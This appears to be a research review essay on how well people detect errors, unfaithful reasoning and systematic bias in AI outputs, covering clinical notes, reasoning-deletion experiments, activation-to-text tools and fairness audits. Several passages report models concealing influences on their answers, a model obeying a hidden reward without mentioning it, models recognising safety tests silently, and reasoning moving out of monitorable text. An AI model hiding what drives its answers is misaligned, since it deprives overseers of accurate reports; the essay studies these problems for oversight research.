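The first figure fits Park and colleagues' finding that people often notice fabricated details. The second doesn't fit a simple division between visible errors and omissions, because doctors caught wrong expansions, which are visible in the text, less often than crowd workers caught omissions. In medical notes, for example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either would look natural in a patient's history. A doctor has to check the original shorthand, or know the patient well, to see that the model picked the wrong one.

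The trial measured edits, which are not quite the same as detections. A doctor might delete an unsupported sentence to shorten the document, or leave a wrong expansion alone because it makes no difference to the child's care. Reviewers judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records had serious consequences. There is no count of the correct statements that doctors removed, so nobody can calculate their *d′*. The trial also took place at a single hospital.

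A smaller audit found a similar result for fabrications. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false claim. The drafts also contained six omissions. The same six physicians had written 36 notes by hand for those cases, and 21 of them left out the same item as the draft. The auditors take this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant. It could also mean that the doctors and the model tend to overlook the same things, which would make it hard for the doctors to notice what a draft lacks.

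PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained planted errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies went out. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Fox and colleagues add that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

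The physicians did no better on the objective errors than on the omissions, which suggests that omissions aren't always harder to see. There were only four flawed replies, so the result may depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. But one would also expect it if the physicians were reading mainly to get the messages answered. A false statement about a patient can read well, and someone who doesn't open the patient's record is no more likely to notice it than to notice an omission.

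Readers who have to search for errors can do much better. In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of how to grade radiology reports, four radiologists listed every error they could find without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They listed an average of 1.3 errors per report when one or two were planted, 2.7 when three or four were, and 4.2 when five to seven were. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they listed only three errors in total. These counts include anything the radiologists objected to, so they don't show exactly how many planted errors were caught, but they suggest that the radiologists found most of them and raised few false alarms.

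Ordinary review can also remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-assisted clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Misheard words often turn a sentence into nonsense, which may make them easier to catch than a language model's fluent mistakes.

But finding errors does not always change a reader's overall verdict. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared AI and physician-written summaries without knowing which was which. They counted 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per physician's summary, and rated the AI summaries less comprehensive. Yet they scored overall quality almost the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI summaries and 3.77 for the physicians'. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent,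 which may have made up for the additional errors, most of which the reviewers considered fairly harmless.

### What makes a flaw easy to see

Whether readers catch an error depends more on what they need in order to notice it than on the kind of error it is. A contradiction is relatively easy to notice because both conflicting statements are in the text. But readers still have to remember the first statement when they reach the second, and almost a third of the crowd workers failed to report a contradiction.

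Readers can easily spot a fabricated detail when they have something to compare it with. Park and colleagues' workers had the picture next to the text, and an emergency doctor is likely to remember whether she put a splint on a child's arm. When readers have no such comparison, as with a research abstract, a fabrication can be as hard to notice as any other error. Yesil's *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (2026) describes a trial in which well-written abstracts persuaded emergency doctors to act on entirely made-up research findings.

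Readers can miss an error even when the evidence is within reach, if nothing prompts them to look at it. The doctors in the discharge trial could presumably have checked each expanded abbreviation against the chart, but they had little reason to suspect a wrong expansion that made medical sense. A reader has a very strong reason to question the claim that a child has a splint when she plainly doesn't.

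Omissions are usually hard to catch. Fox and colleagues, discussing AI graders, write that an omission leaves no text to point at. A reader needs her own idea of what the text should contain, and if she would have left out the same thing, she is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Telling readers what to look for might help. When Park and colleagues gave an AI grader definitions of the three error types, it caught 79% of the omissions instead of 31%, without raising more false alarms. Nobody has run the same comparison with the human readers in their study.

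One evaluator can miss a flaw that is obvious to another. Two of the three AI scribes in *One note in three* described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call knows she didn't examine the patient. A colleague who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt the examination unless the consultation is also recorded as a telephone call.

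## Can readers tell whether the stated reasons produced the answer?

A reader who has the applicant's file can in principle find any contradiction, fabricated detail or omission in an explanation, but the file doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether the stated reasons produced the answer. If one bank's model refuses an applicant because of her income and another bank's model refuses her because of her debts, both can still write "income too low for the amount requested". The reader sees the same file and the same wording in both cases, so she cannot tell which explanation is faithful.

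Readers can occasionally spot an unfaithful explanation. If a model rejects an applicant but all its stated reasons favour approval, something else must have contributed to the decision. But when the reasons do fit the answer, that is only weak evidence that they produced it, because a language model can write fitting reasons for either answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for two versions of one loan application.

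The reasoning that many language models write before answering looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards. A model generates each piece of text based on what it has already written, so this reasoning can affect the answer. That doesn't establish whether readers can tell which parts had an effect, but researchers can test this.

### Removing one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, treated each sentence of a reasoning text as a step. A later step depends on an earlier one, by their definition, if deleting the earlier one and leaving everything else in place makes the model write something with a different meaning at the later point. If M(*q*, *text*) is the next sentence that the model writes after question *q* and some reasoning text, then

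step *t* depends on step *c* if and only if M(*q*, all steps before *t*) and M(*q*, all steps before *t* except *c*) differ in meaning

The definition excludes the step immediately before *t*, because a model that has lost its last sentence will simply write that sentence again.

Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers then deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence, always using the most probable continuation so that random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and excluded the rest. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and agreed with every rating.

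In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. After six sentences of reasoning it wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to decide which of these earlier steps that sentence depended on:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
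- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because only B mentions 60 metres. The model wrote much the same sentence without B, but when the researchers deleted C, it began "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Participants even got the start of this alternative sentence as a hint.

The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each answered 50 such questions, with bonuses for high scores. On average they got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. With 4,000 answers, the small advantage over guessing is probably real, but it would be of little use to anyone trying to follow a model's reasoning. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better than the others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. Levy and colleagues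 infer that even exceptional ability would give no advantage, but this goes beyond their evidence because they did not recruit specialists in how language models work.

The average combines two very different scores, 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, which suggests that something in those texts led participants to the wrong sentences. With only about 25 questions per model, the choice of questions may explain part of the difference.

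Majority votes were somewhat more accurate than individual answers. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These popular choices were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text. The 40% figure must be correct, because 10 out of 25 is 40% and no whole number out of 25 gives 42%. Someone guessing on 25 questions would get ten or more right about 7% of the time, so even when readers strongly agreed, their choices were not clearly better than chance.

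### Reliance or sensitivity to wording?

The result depends on what deleting a sentence reveals. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Readers most often answered that this doubt depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. According to the test, it depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." When that sentence was deleted, the model went straight on to state the total.

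"Okay, let's see" doesn't seem like a reason to doubt a sum. A casual opening may make a casual interruption more likely later, or the model may have been so close to undecided that almost any edit would have changed what it wrote. Suppose the model gives a 51% probability to continuing James's problem with the length of a sprint and 49% to continuing with a plan, and deleting a filler phrase reverses those figures. Because the model always took the more probable continuation, the test would record a completely different sentence, even though the deletion shifted each probability by only two percentage points.

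Levy and colleagues could have measured the size of each effect by using random sampling to have the model regenerate the later sentence many times, with and without the earlier step. They could also have replaced the earlier step with a paraphrase. If paraphrasing changed the later sentence as often as deletion did, the effect would come from the step's wording rather than its content. They report neither check, so their test cannot separate reliance on a sentence's meaning from sensitivity to its wording.

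The test can also miss a fact that the model relied on. James's 60 metres appears in the question as well as in step B, so the model could still use it after step B was deleted. In a problem about sheep in three cities, participants most often chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test counted this choice as wrong, but the researchers had deleted only the first copy of the statement, and the model had repeated the same fact just before the sentence in question. Participants who thought the model was using this fact may well have been right.

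Levy and colleagues can reply, in part, that their definition concerns causes. A filler phrase that changes what comes next is a cause, whether or not it contains a reason, and a reader who skips it has missed something about how the model works. This seems right, and it makes the experiment good evidence that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence. But they also argue that readers who get these dependencies wrong cannot determine what strategy the model used. A reader could correctly think that the model got 540 by multiplying 3 by 3 by 60 without knowing that "Hmm, let me break this down" affected which fact came next.

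Many of the changes that the test detected may concern only the order of the steps or the phrasing, because the problems were easy. Both models solved all 15, and every fact they needed was in the question, so few sentences in the reasoning contained anything that the model could not recover after a deletion. In harder work, a crucial intermediate result might appear only once, and deleting it could change everything that followed. Readers might find that dependence easier to spot, but they would have to follow a longer text about a less familiar subject. Levy and colleagues chose school arithmetic so that participants could concentrate on the links between steps. They expect the same pattern in other fields, but this experiment does not show whether readers would do better or worse there.

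### Rating an explanation's faithfulness

Researchers can also ask people directly how faithful an explanation seems. Aziz (2026) did this in a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*. Eight people judged 100 decisions about whether a text was hate speech, each shown in four versions. One version gave only the label from a classifier called BERT. The other three had explanations from a GPT model. The GPT model worked alone in the first of these, was given BERT's label in the second, and in the third was given both the label and scores estimating how much each word had contributed to it. Participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, which produced 9,600 ratings.

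Participants' ratings of faithfulness had almost no relation to measured faithfulness, with correlations below 0.03. Their trust ratings for wrong classifications averaged 96% to 98% of those for right ones. Adding the word scores raised faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but did not make participants better at telling the explanations apart.

The correlation is doubtful evidence that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation, because of how Aziz measured faithfulness. The ground truth came from a dataset in which people had marked the words they considered good reasons for a label. The classifier may have relied on different words, and an explanation that correctly named them would have scored badly. The study therefore shows that eight people's ratings did not follow other people's choice of words, which is little evidence of whether the eight could detect faithfulness. The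 trust ratings do not have this problem, since they depend only on whether the classification was right.

### The argument over scoring plausibility

That ground truth reflects a common mistake, which *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* explains. Human labels are a reasonable standard for testing a classifier, because the classifier is supposed to match what people know about the world. An explanation method is supposed to show what is happening inside the model, so it should be judged against the model's own decision process, which may not resemble a person's.

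The critique gives the example of a model that recognises a bee by the flower it is sitting on. People would rate an explanation that points to the flower as implausible, even though it correctly shows what the model relied on. A developer who chose explanation methods by these ratings would be more likely to discard the one that revealed the problem.

The critique also presents a theorem about people and models working together. If an explanation's plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right, the pair can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. Persuasive explanations lead her to accept 90% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong, and she uses her own judgement for the rest. Their joint accuracy is then

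0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

Making the explanations even more convincing would bring the figure closer to 80% but never above it, and the bank could get 80% without her. If she instead accepted 90% of the right recommendations and only 30% of the wrong ones, joint accuracy would be about 87%. The gain comes entirely from explanations that look worse when the model is wrong. Aziz's trust ratings hardly fell for wrong classifications, which suggests that explanations do not always look worse in those cases.

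This calculation assumes that the officer's own judgement is equally good on the cases where she defers and the cases where she doesn't. An officer who knew which applications she found difficult could defer on those and outperform the model, even if its explanations were uninformative. So the theorem is a good argument against making explanations more convincing in every case, but it does not prove that a person adds nothing.

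Plausibility can still be worth measuring if researchers have already established that an explanation method is reasonably faithful. An odd-looking explanation is then a useful sign that the model may be relying on something it shouldn't. A developer could measure how well plausibility separates right decisions from wrong ones, and use the result to improve the method. The critique recommends this approach, with plausibility as an intermediate measurement and better decisions as the goal.

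People also need to understand an explanation to use it, and familiar reasons are easier to follow. The critique accepts this but points out that a designer can make unfamiliar reasons clear in other ways, such as a caption saying that the highlighted area is a flower. Agarwal and colleagues add that the importance of each property depends on the use. They treat learning differently from medicine, where a doctor who acts on an unfaithful explanation may harm a patient. A pupil who asks why 2*x* + 5 = 15 gives *x* = 5 needs a sound argument that she can follow, and it hardly matters whether the model found the answer that way. A developer building an AI tutor has good reason to ask pupils which explanations they find clear, as long as nobody reports their answers as evidence of faithfulness.

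### How often do reasoning texts leave out an influence?

To measure such omissions, researchers first have to show that something influenced the answer. They change one part of the input, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the stated reasons mention that part.

Agarwal and colleagues describe early versions of this approach from 2023. Turpin and colleagues changed the order of the answer options in multiple-choice questions. In one example, a model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It first said yes, because throw-ins are common in football. With the options swapped, it said no, because midfielders like Silva do not usually take them. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

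Lanham and colleagues cut the model's reasoning text short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stayed the same, they took this as a sign that it had not depended on the reasoning. That inference is weaker for easy questions, where a model may correct an inserted mistake or work out the missing part again.

The models in those experiments are now several generations old. Among more recent results, the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues comes closest to a usable estimate of how often a model's stated reasons omit a factor that changed its answer. In cases where religion changed the loan decision, nearly 88% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses did not mention religion.

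*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number. When the model's background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. This is clear evidence of an unstated influence, but it doesn't show how often such influences occur. The researchers call the behaviour brittle, and their sample response is only the number 42, which left the model no room to give reasons.

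These results do not give a general omission rate, because a model may be much more likely to mention an applicant's debts than her religion, and researchers can only count influences they thought to test. The rate may also be rising. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is concerned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also found the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

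A bank can change an input, such as the income figure, and see whether the answer changes, without relying on the reasoning text. It doesn't need access to the inside of the model, but it must be able to run the model many times and know what to change. The test can also miss a reason that another reason duplicates, much as the deletion test missed repeated facts. If low income and high debts both contributed to a refusal and either was enough to cause it, raising the income alone would not change the answer.

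### Translating internal activity into text

Looking inside the model could reveal influences that nobody thought to test. While a language model processes text, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two modified copies of a model to put activations into words. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, on the assumption that a description must contain much of an activation's information if the activation can be rebuilt from it.

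They score the match as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions are easy to read, but the training does not directly reward accuracy. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anyone can catch that error by checking the prompt, but a false statement about the model's internal state would be much harder to catch and might sound just as convincing. Readers of these descriptions therefore face the same difficulty as readers of the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring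 words.

They also tested some descriptions by editing them and checking whether the model's output changed. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of the rhyme, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the second copy to convert both versions back into numbers. They then added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked only about half the time, but when it was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. These results show that the descriptions captured something that affected the output, at least in those two cases.

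The two alternatives to reading work well together. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They eventually found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. The descriptions helped the researchers decide where to look, and the changed input and the training data provided the evidence.

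Researchers have also used the method to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations contained such signs in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, but less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let be used for training.

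The smaller figures of this kind need caution because the method leaves many chances for a false alarm. The researchers sampled 50 words from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if the description of even one suggested a test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a summary of recent research, notes that the rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, but that the method also flagged 4% of transcripts from real use. A rate of 5%, unlike one of 26%, is not well above that level. These figures also don't measure how often a hidden belief changed an answer, since a model might recognise a familiar programming problem and still solve it the same way.

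Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help auditors find a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools, so they still failed in most attempts. Describing every part of a long transcript is also impractical, because the method generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

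Other methods of reading internal activity take less work but reveal less. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. They present the work as preliminary.

Because the descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic's researchers try to confirm a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the growth of unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations. These tools require access to the activations, which a bank that rents a closed model over the internet does not normally have.

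## Why do systematic errors escape case-by-case review?

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, although the two groups are equally qualified. This could happen if the model requires a slightly higher income from group B. When it rejects someone from that group and gives the reason as "income too low for the amount requested", the income is modest and did lead to the rejection, but the explanation omits that the model would have approved an applicant from group A with the same income. This is a systematic error, a fault in a system's decision-making that recurs across cases and may not be visible in any one of them.

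### Why no single file shows the gap

The model refuses loans to 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B. The 100 additional refusals are probably borderline applications, since a small handicap wouldn't change the decision on a very strong or very weak one. A loan officer could defend either decision on a borderline application, so these refusals look reasonable individually. To recognise one as unfair, she would have to know what the model would have decided if the same person had belonged to group A, but the file records only the actual decision. The model may instead be too generous to group A, in which case the mistakes are approvals, which nobody complains about.

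Reading more files helps less than one might expect. If the officer read ten files from each group, she would see six approvals from group A and five from group B on average, but in about 41% of such samples, group B would by chance have at least as many approvals as group A. To notice the difference, she would also have to know each applicant's group and keep count, and someone who reviews files one at a time has little reason to do either.

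People can miss even a rule that has no exceptions. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Each of 83 online participants reviewed the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The additional information was accurate, but none of it helped to show whether the model was fair.

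Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close, for example by naming race and family income. Of the 28 participants who saw the least, 12 reported some problem with race or gender, and those who saw more were less likely to report one. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. One of the reassuring statistics was the model's 93.7% accuracy, which is slightly worse than the 94.8% from predicting that every candidate will pass.

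The participants were not professional reviewers, and eight cases are very few. But the profiles stated race and gender, and the model applied its rule every time, so the rule was much easier to notice than a ten-point difference in approval rates would be.

### How many cases an audit needs

A statistical audit compares outcomes between groups and ignores how the individual decisions read. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases this takes. With equal numbers from each group, the loan example needs

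*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so an audit of a fair model would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means that even with 385 cases per group, one audit in five would miss a real gap of this size. The products in the middle measure how much each group's approvals vary by chance.

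Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, an audit needs many more cases to find a small gap. If the model approved 55% of group B instead of 50%, the audit would need about 1,530 cases per group, and for a gap of two points it would need about 9,500. Unequal group sizes also increase the number needed. With the original gap, if only one applicant in ten belonged to group B and the bank sampled applications as they came in, it would need about 2,170 cases in total instead of 770. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) reports the same difficulty with another measure of fairness, where even 2,000 cases gave low power when the groups or outcomes were unbalanced.

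*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the number of cases an auditor needs to detect it, so a bias that takes more cases to detect counts as smaller. However, a bias can be hard to detect and still affect many people. If 100,000 people from group B applied each year, a ten-point gap would mean 10,000 more refusals.

An auditor can compare approval rates without knowing who would have repaid, but the comparison shows unfairness only if the groups are equally qualified, which the loan example assumed. The bank could avoid that assumption by comparing how often the model refuses creditworthy people in each group, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This second kind of comparison can also require more cases. In an example by Singh and colleagues, a model predicted people's incomes, and comparing how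 often it correctly identified the actual positives in each group took about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing how often it gave a positive prediction.

### Changing only the group

A matched-pair test, such as Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment with religion in loan applications, also avoids the problem of qualifications. Only the applicant's group changes within each pair, so differences between applicants cancel out and the auditor usually needs fewer cases. Suppose the model refuses 12% of applicants only when they belong to group B and 2% only when they belong to group A, again a ten-point gap. By the usual approximation for paired data, about 110 pairs would give the same statistical power as 770 separate applications.

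Auditors often analyse the pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions got the same decision. If the group made no difference, about half of the remaining pairs would favour each group. In the example, six out of seven go against group B.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used this design to test four small, openly available language models on mortgage decisions. They took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one, they made a copy that replaced the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Neither version stated the applicant's race.

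Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods but only 34.0% of the copies. Instructing the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, decided almost identically for both versions. But when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version, as the other models did. The differences were small (Llama-3.1-8B's largest was 2.46 reasons against 2.27), but applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix before they reapply. An audit that only counted approvals would have missed these differences.

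A person reading the refusals would probably have missed both problems. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons, such as the debt-to-income ratio or insufficient cash, and none refers to the neighbourhood. A refusal that depended on the neighbourhood would therefore come with an ordinary financial reason or "other".

These models are much weaker than the best ones now available, so the gaps may differ in size in current systems. The paired neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income, which may explain a little of the effect.

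Matched-pair tests also have limits, because the result can depend on how the auditor signals the group. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues changed the neighbourhood, whereas *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts that differ in whether the applicant has a typically Black or a typically White name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and the apparent bias varied in size and even in direction. Models can also infer someone's identity from dialect or writing style, so an auditor who changes the name but keeps the applicant's covering letter may leave other signals of the original group in place.

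The test can also miss unfairness in a model. Suppose the model marks people down for moving house often, and that moving often is more common in group B but unrelated to whether someone repays a loan. If the auditor changes only the stated group, the address history stays the same and so does the decision. A comparison of approval rates would still show the gap between the groups. Neither method replaces the other, and neither reveals a fault that affects both groups equally, such as ignoring everyone's debts.

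### A fault that people could see

The address history is an example of a spurious correlation, a pattern that links a feature to the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on such a pattern can still score well because the test data often contain it too, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

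In the best-known demonstration, from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They trained it on only 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and no snow behind any husky. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

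They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations that marked the parts of each image that led to the prediction.

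| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Inspection worked here because the cue was visible. An explanation that highlights snow and leaves out the animal looks wrong to anyone who knows what a wolf is. It also helped that the students knew about spurious correlations and that the ten photographs included one counterexample of each kind. The experiment had no control group that looked again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the pictures and questions a second time. But it would be surprising if that explained most of a rise as large as 12 to 25.

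Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that explanations can be a better guide than a test score. They trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied heavily on irrelevant features such as authors' names. The other was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of these features. On test posts from the same collection, the flawed classifier was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned one 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, their accuracy was 57.3% and 69.0%. A developer who relied on the first test would have chosen the worse classifier, but crowd workers who compared explanations for a few posts were good at choosing the better one. They needed only to know that an author's name is weak evidence of a post's subject. A loan officer can't spot an error this way when a refusal cites income, because income is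 a good reason to refuse a loan.

### When people don't know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations still help when nobody has told the user what might be wrong. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To build a faulty model, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For instance, they put the tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones.

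They confirmed each fault by taking images that had no cue and that the model had placed in another class, adding the cue, and measuring

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the class linked to the cue

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all of them. The experiment therefore had a reliable ground truth, which is rare in studies of explanations.

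In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, assessed classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers randomly chose who would receive a warning about possible spurious cues. Participants saw only predictions or predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap of the important parts of the image, scores for how strongly the prediction depended on particular concepts, or the training images that had influenced the prediction most. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. These are the median ratings:

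| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. People who saw only predictions rated it 4, while those who saw explanations rated it 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their doubts had little to do with the fault. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Those who saw only predictions still rated it 4, so the warning did not help by itself.

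Concept scores probably worked best after a warning because the user has to choose a concept, collect images that contain it and then measure how sensitive the model is to it. A user who suspects the hospital tag can test for it directly, but one who doesn't will test the bones and joints that a radiologist looks at, and Adebayo and colleagues could not use those scores to tell faulty models from normal ones. A heatmap can reveal the tag only if the user is looking at an image that contains it. Even then, heatmaps often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it, which could lead an alert user to raise a false alarm. Neither method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

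This also helps explain why the husky experiment went so well. The students weren't warned about the fault, but the researchers had chosen photographs that showed it. A person checking an unfamiliar model would first have to find such photographs.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, are more hopeful about the explanations themselves, though not about the people reading them. They replaced the human reader with a program that sees an explanation and guesses whether it came from a faulty model. For each of three artificial cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The program learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and faced those of the remaining 30 in the test. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is the score for guessing.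 The ranges below cover the three cues:

| | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores are above 0.5, so every kind of explanation contained some information about the fault. With the three-dimensional scenes, the program could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use.

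The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues measured what people and simple comparisons can get out of an explanation, while Cardozo and colleagues measured what it contains. The program also had an advantage over a human reader. It had been trained on many models with exactly the fault it was looking for, so in that sense the fault was not an unknown one. The results are a reason to build better detection tools, but they do not show that a bank could use this method to find an unexpected fault in its own model.

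More recent tools look for patterns across many explanations before a person judges anything. The method in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) collects the sounds that explain a classifier's decisions, has AI models describe them, and lists the concepts that recur. The list showed, for example, that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide whether that is a fault, but no longer has to guess which patterns to look for.

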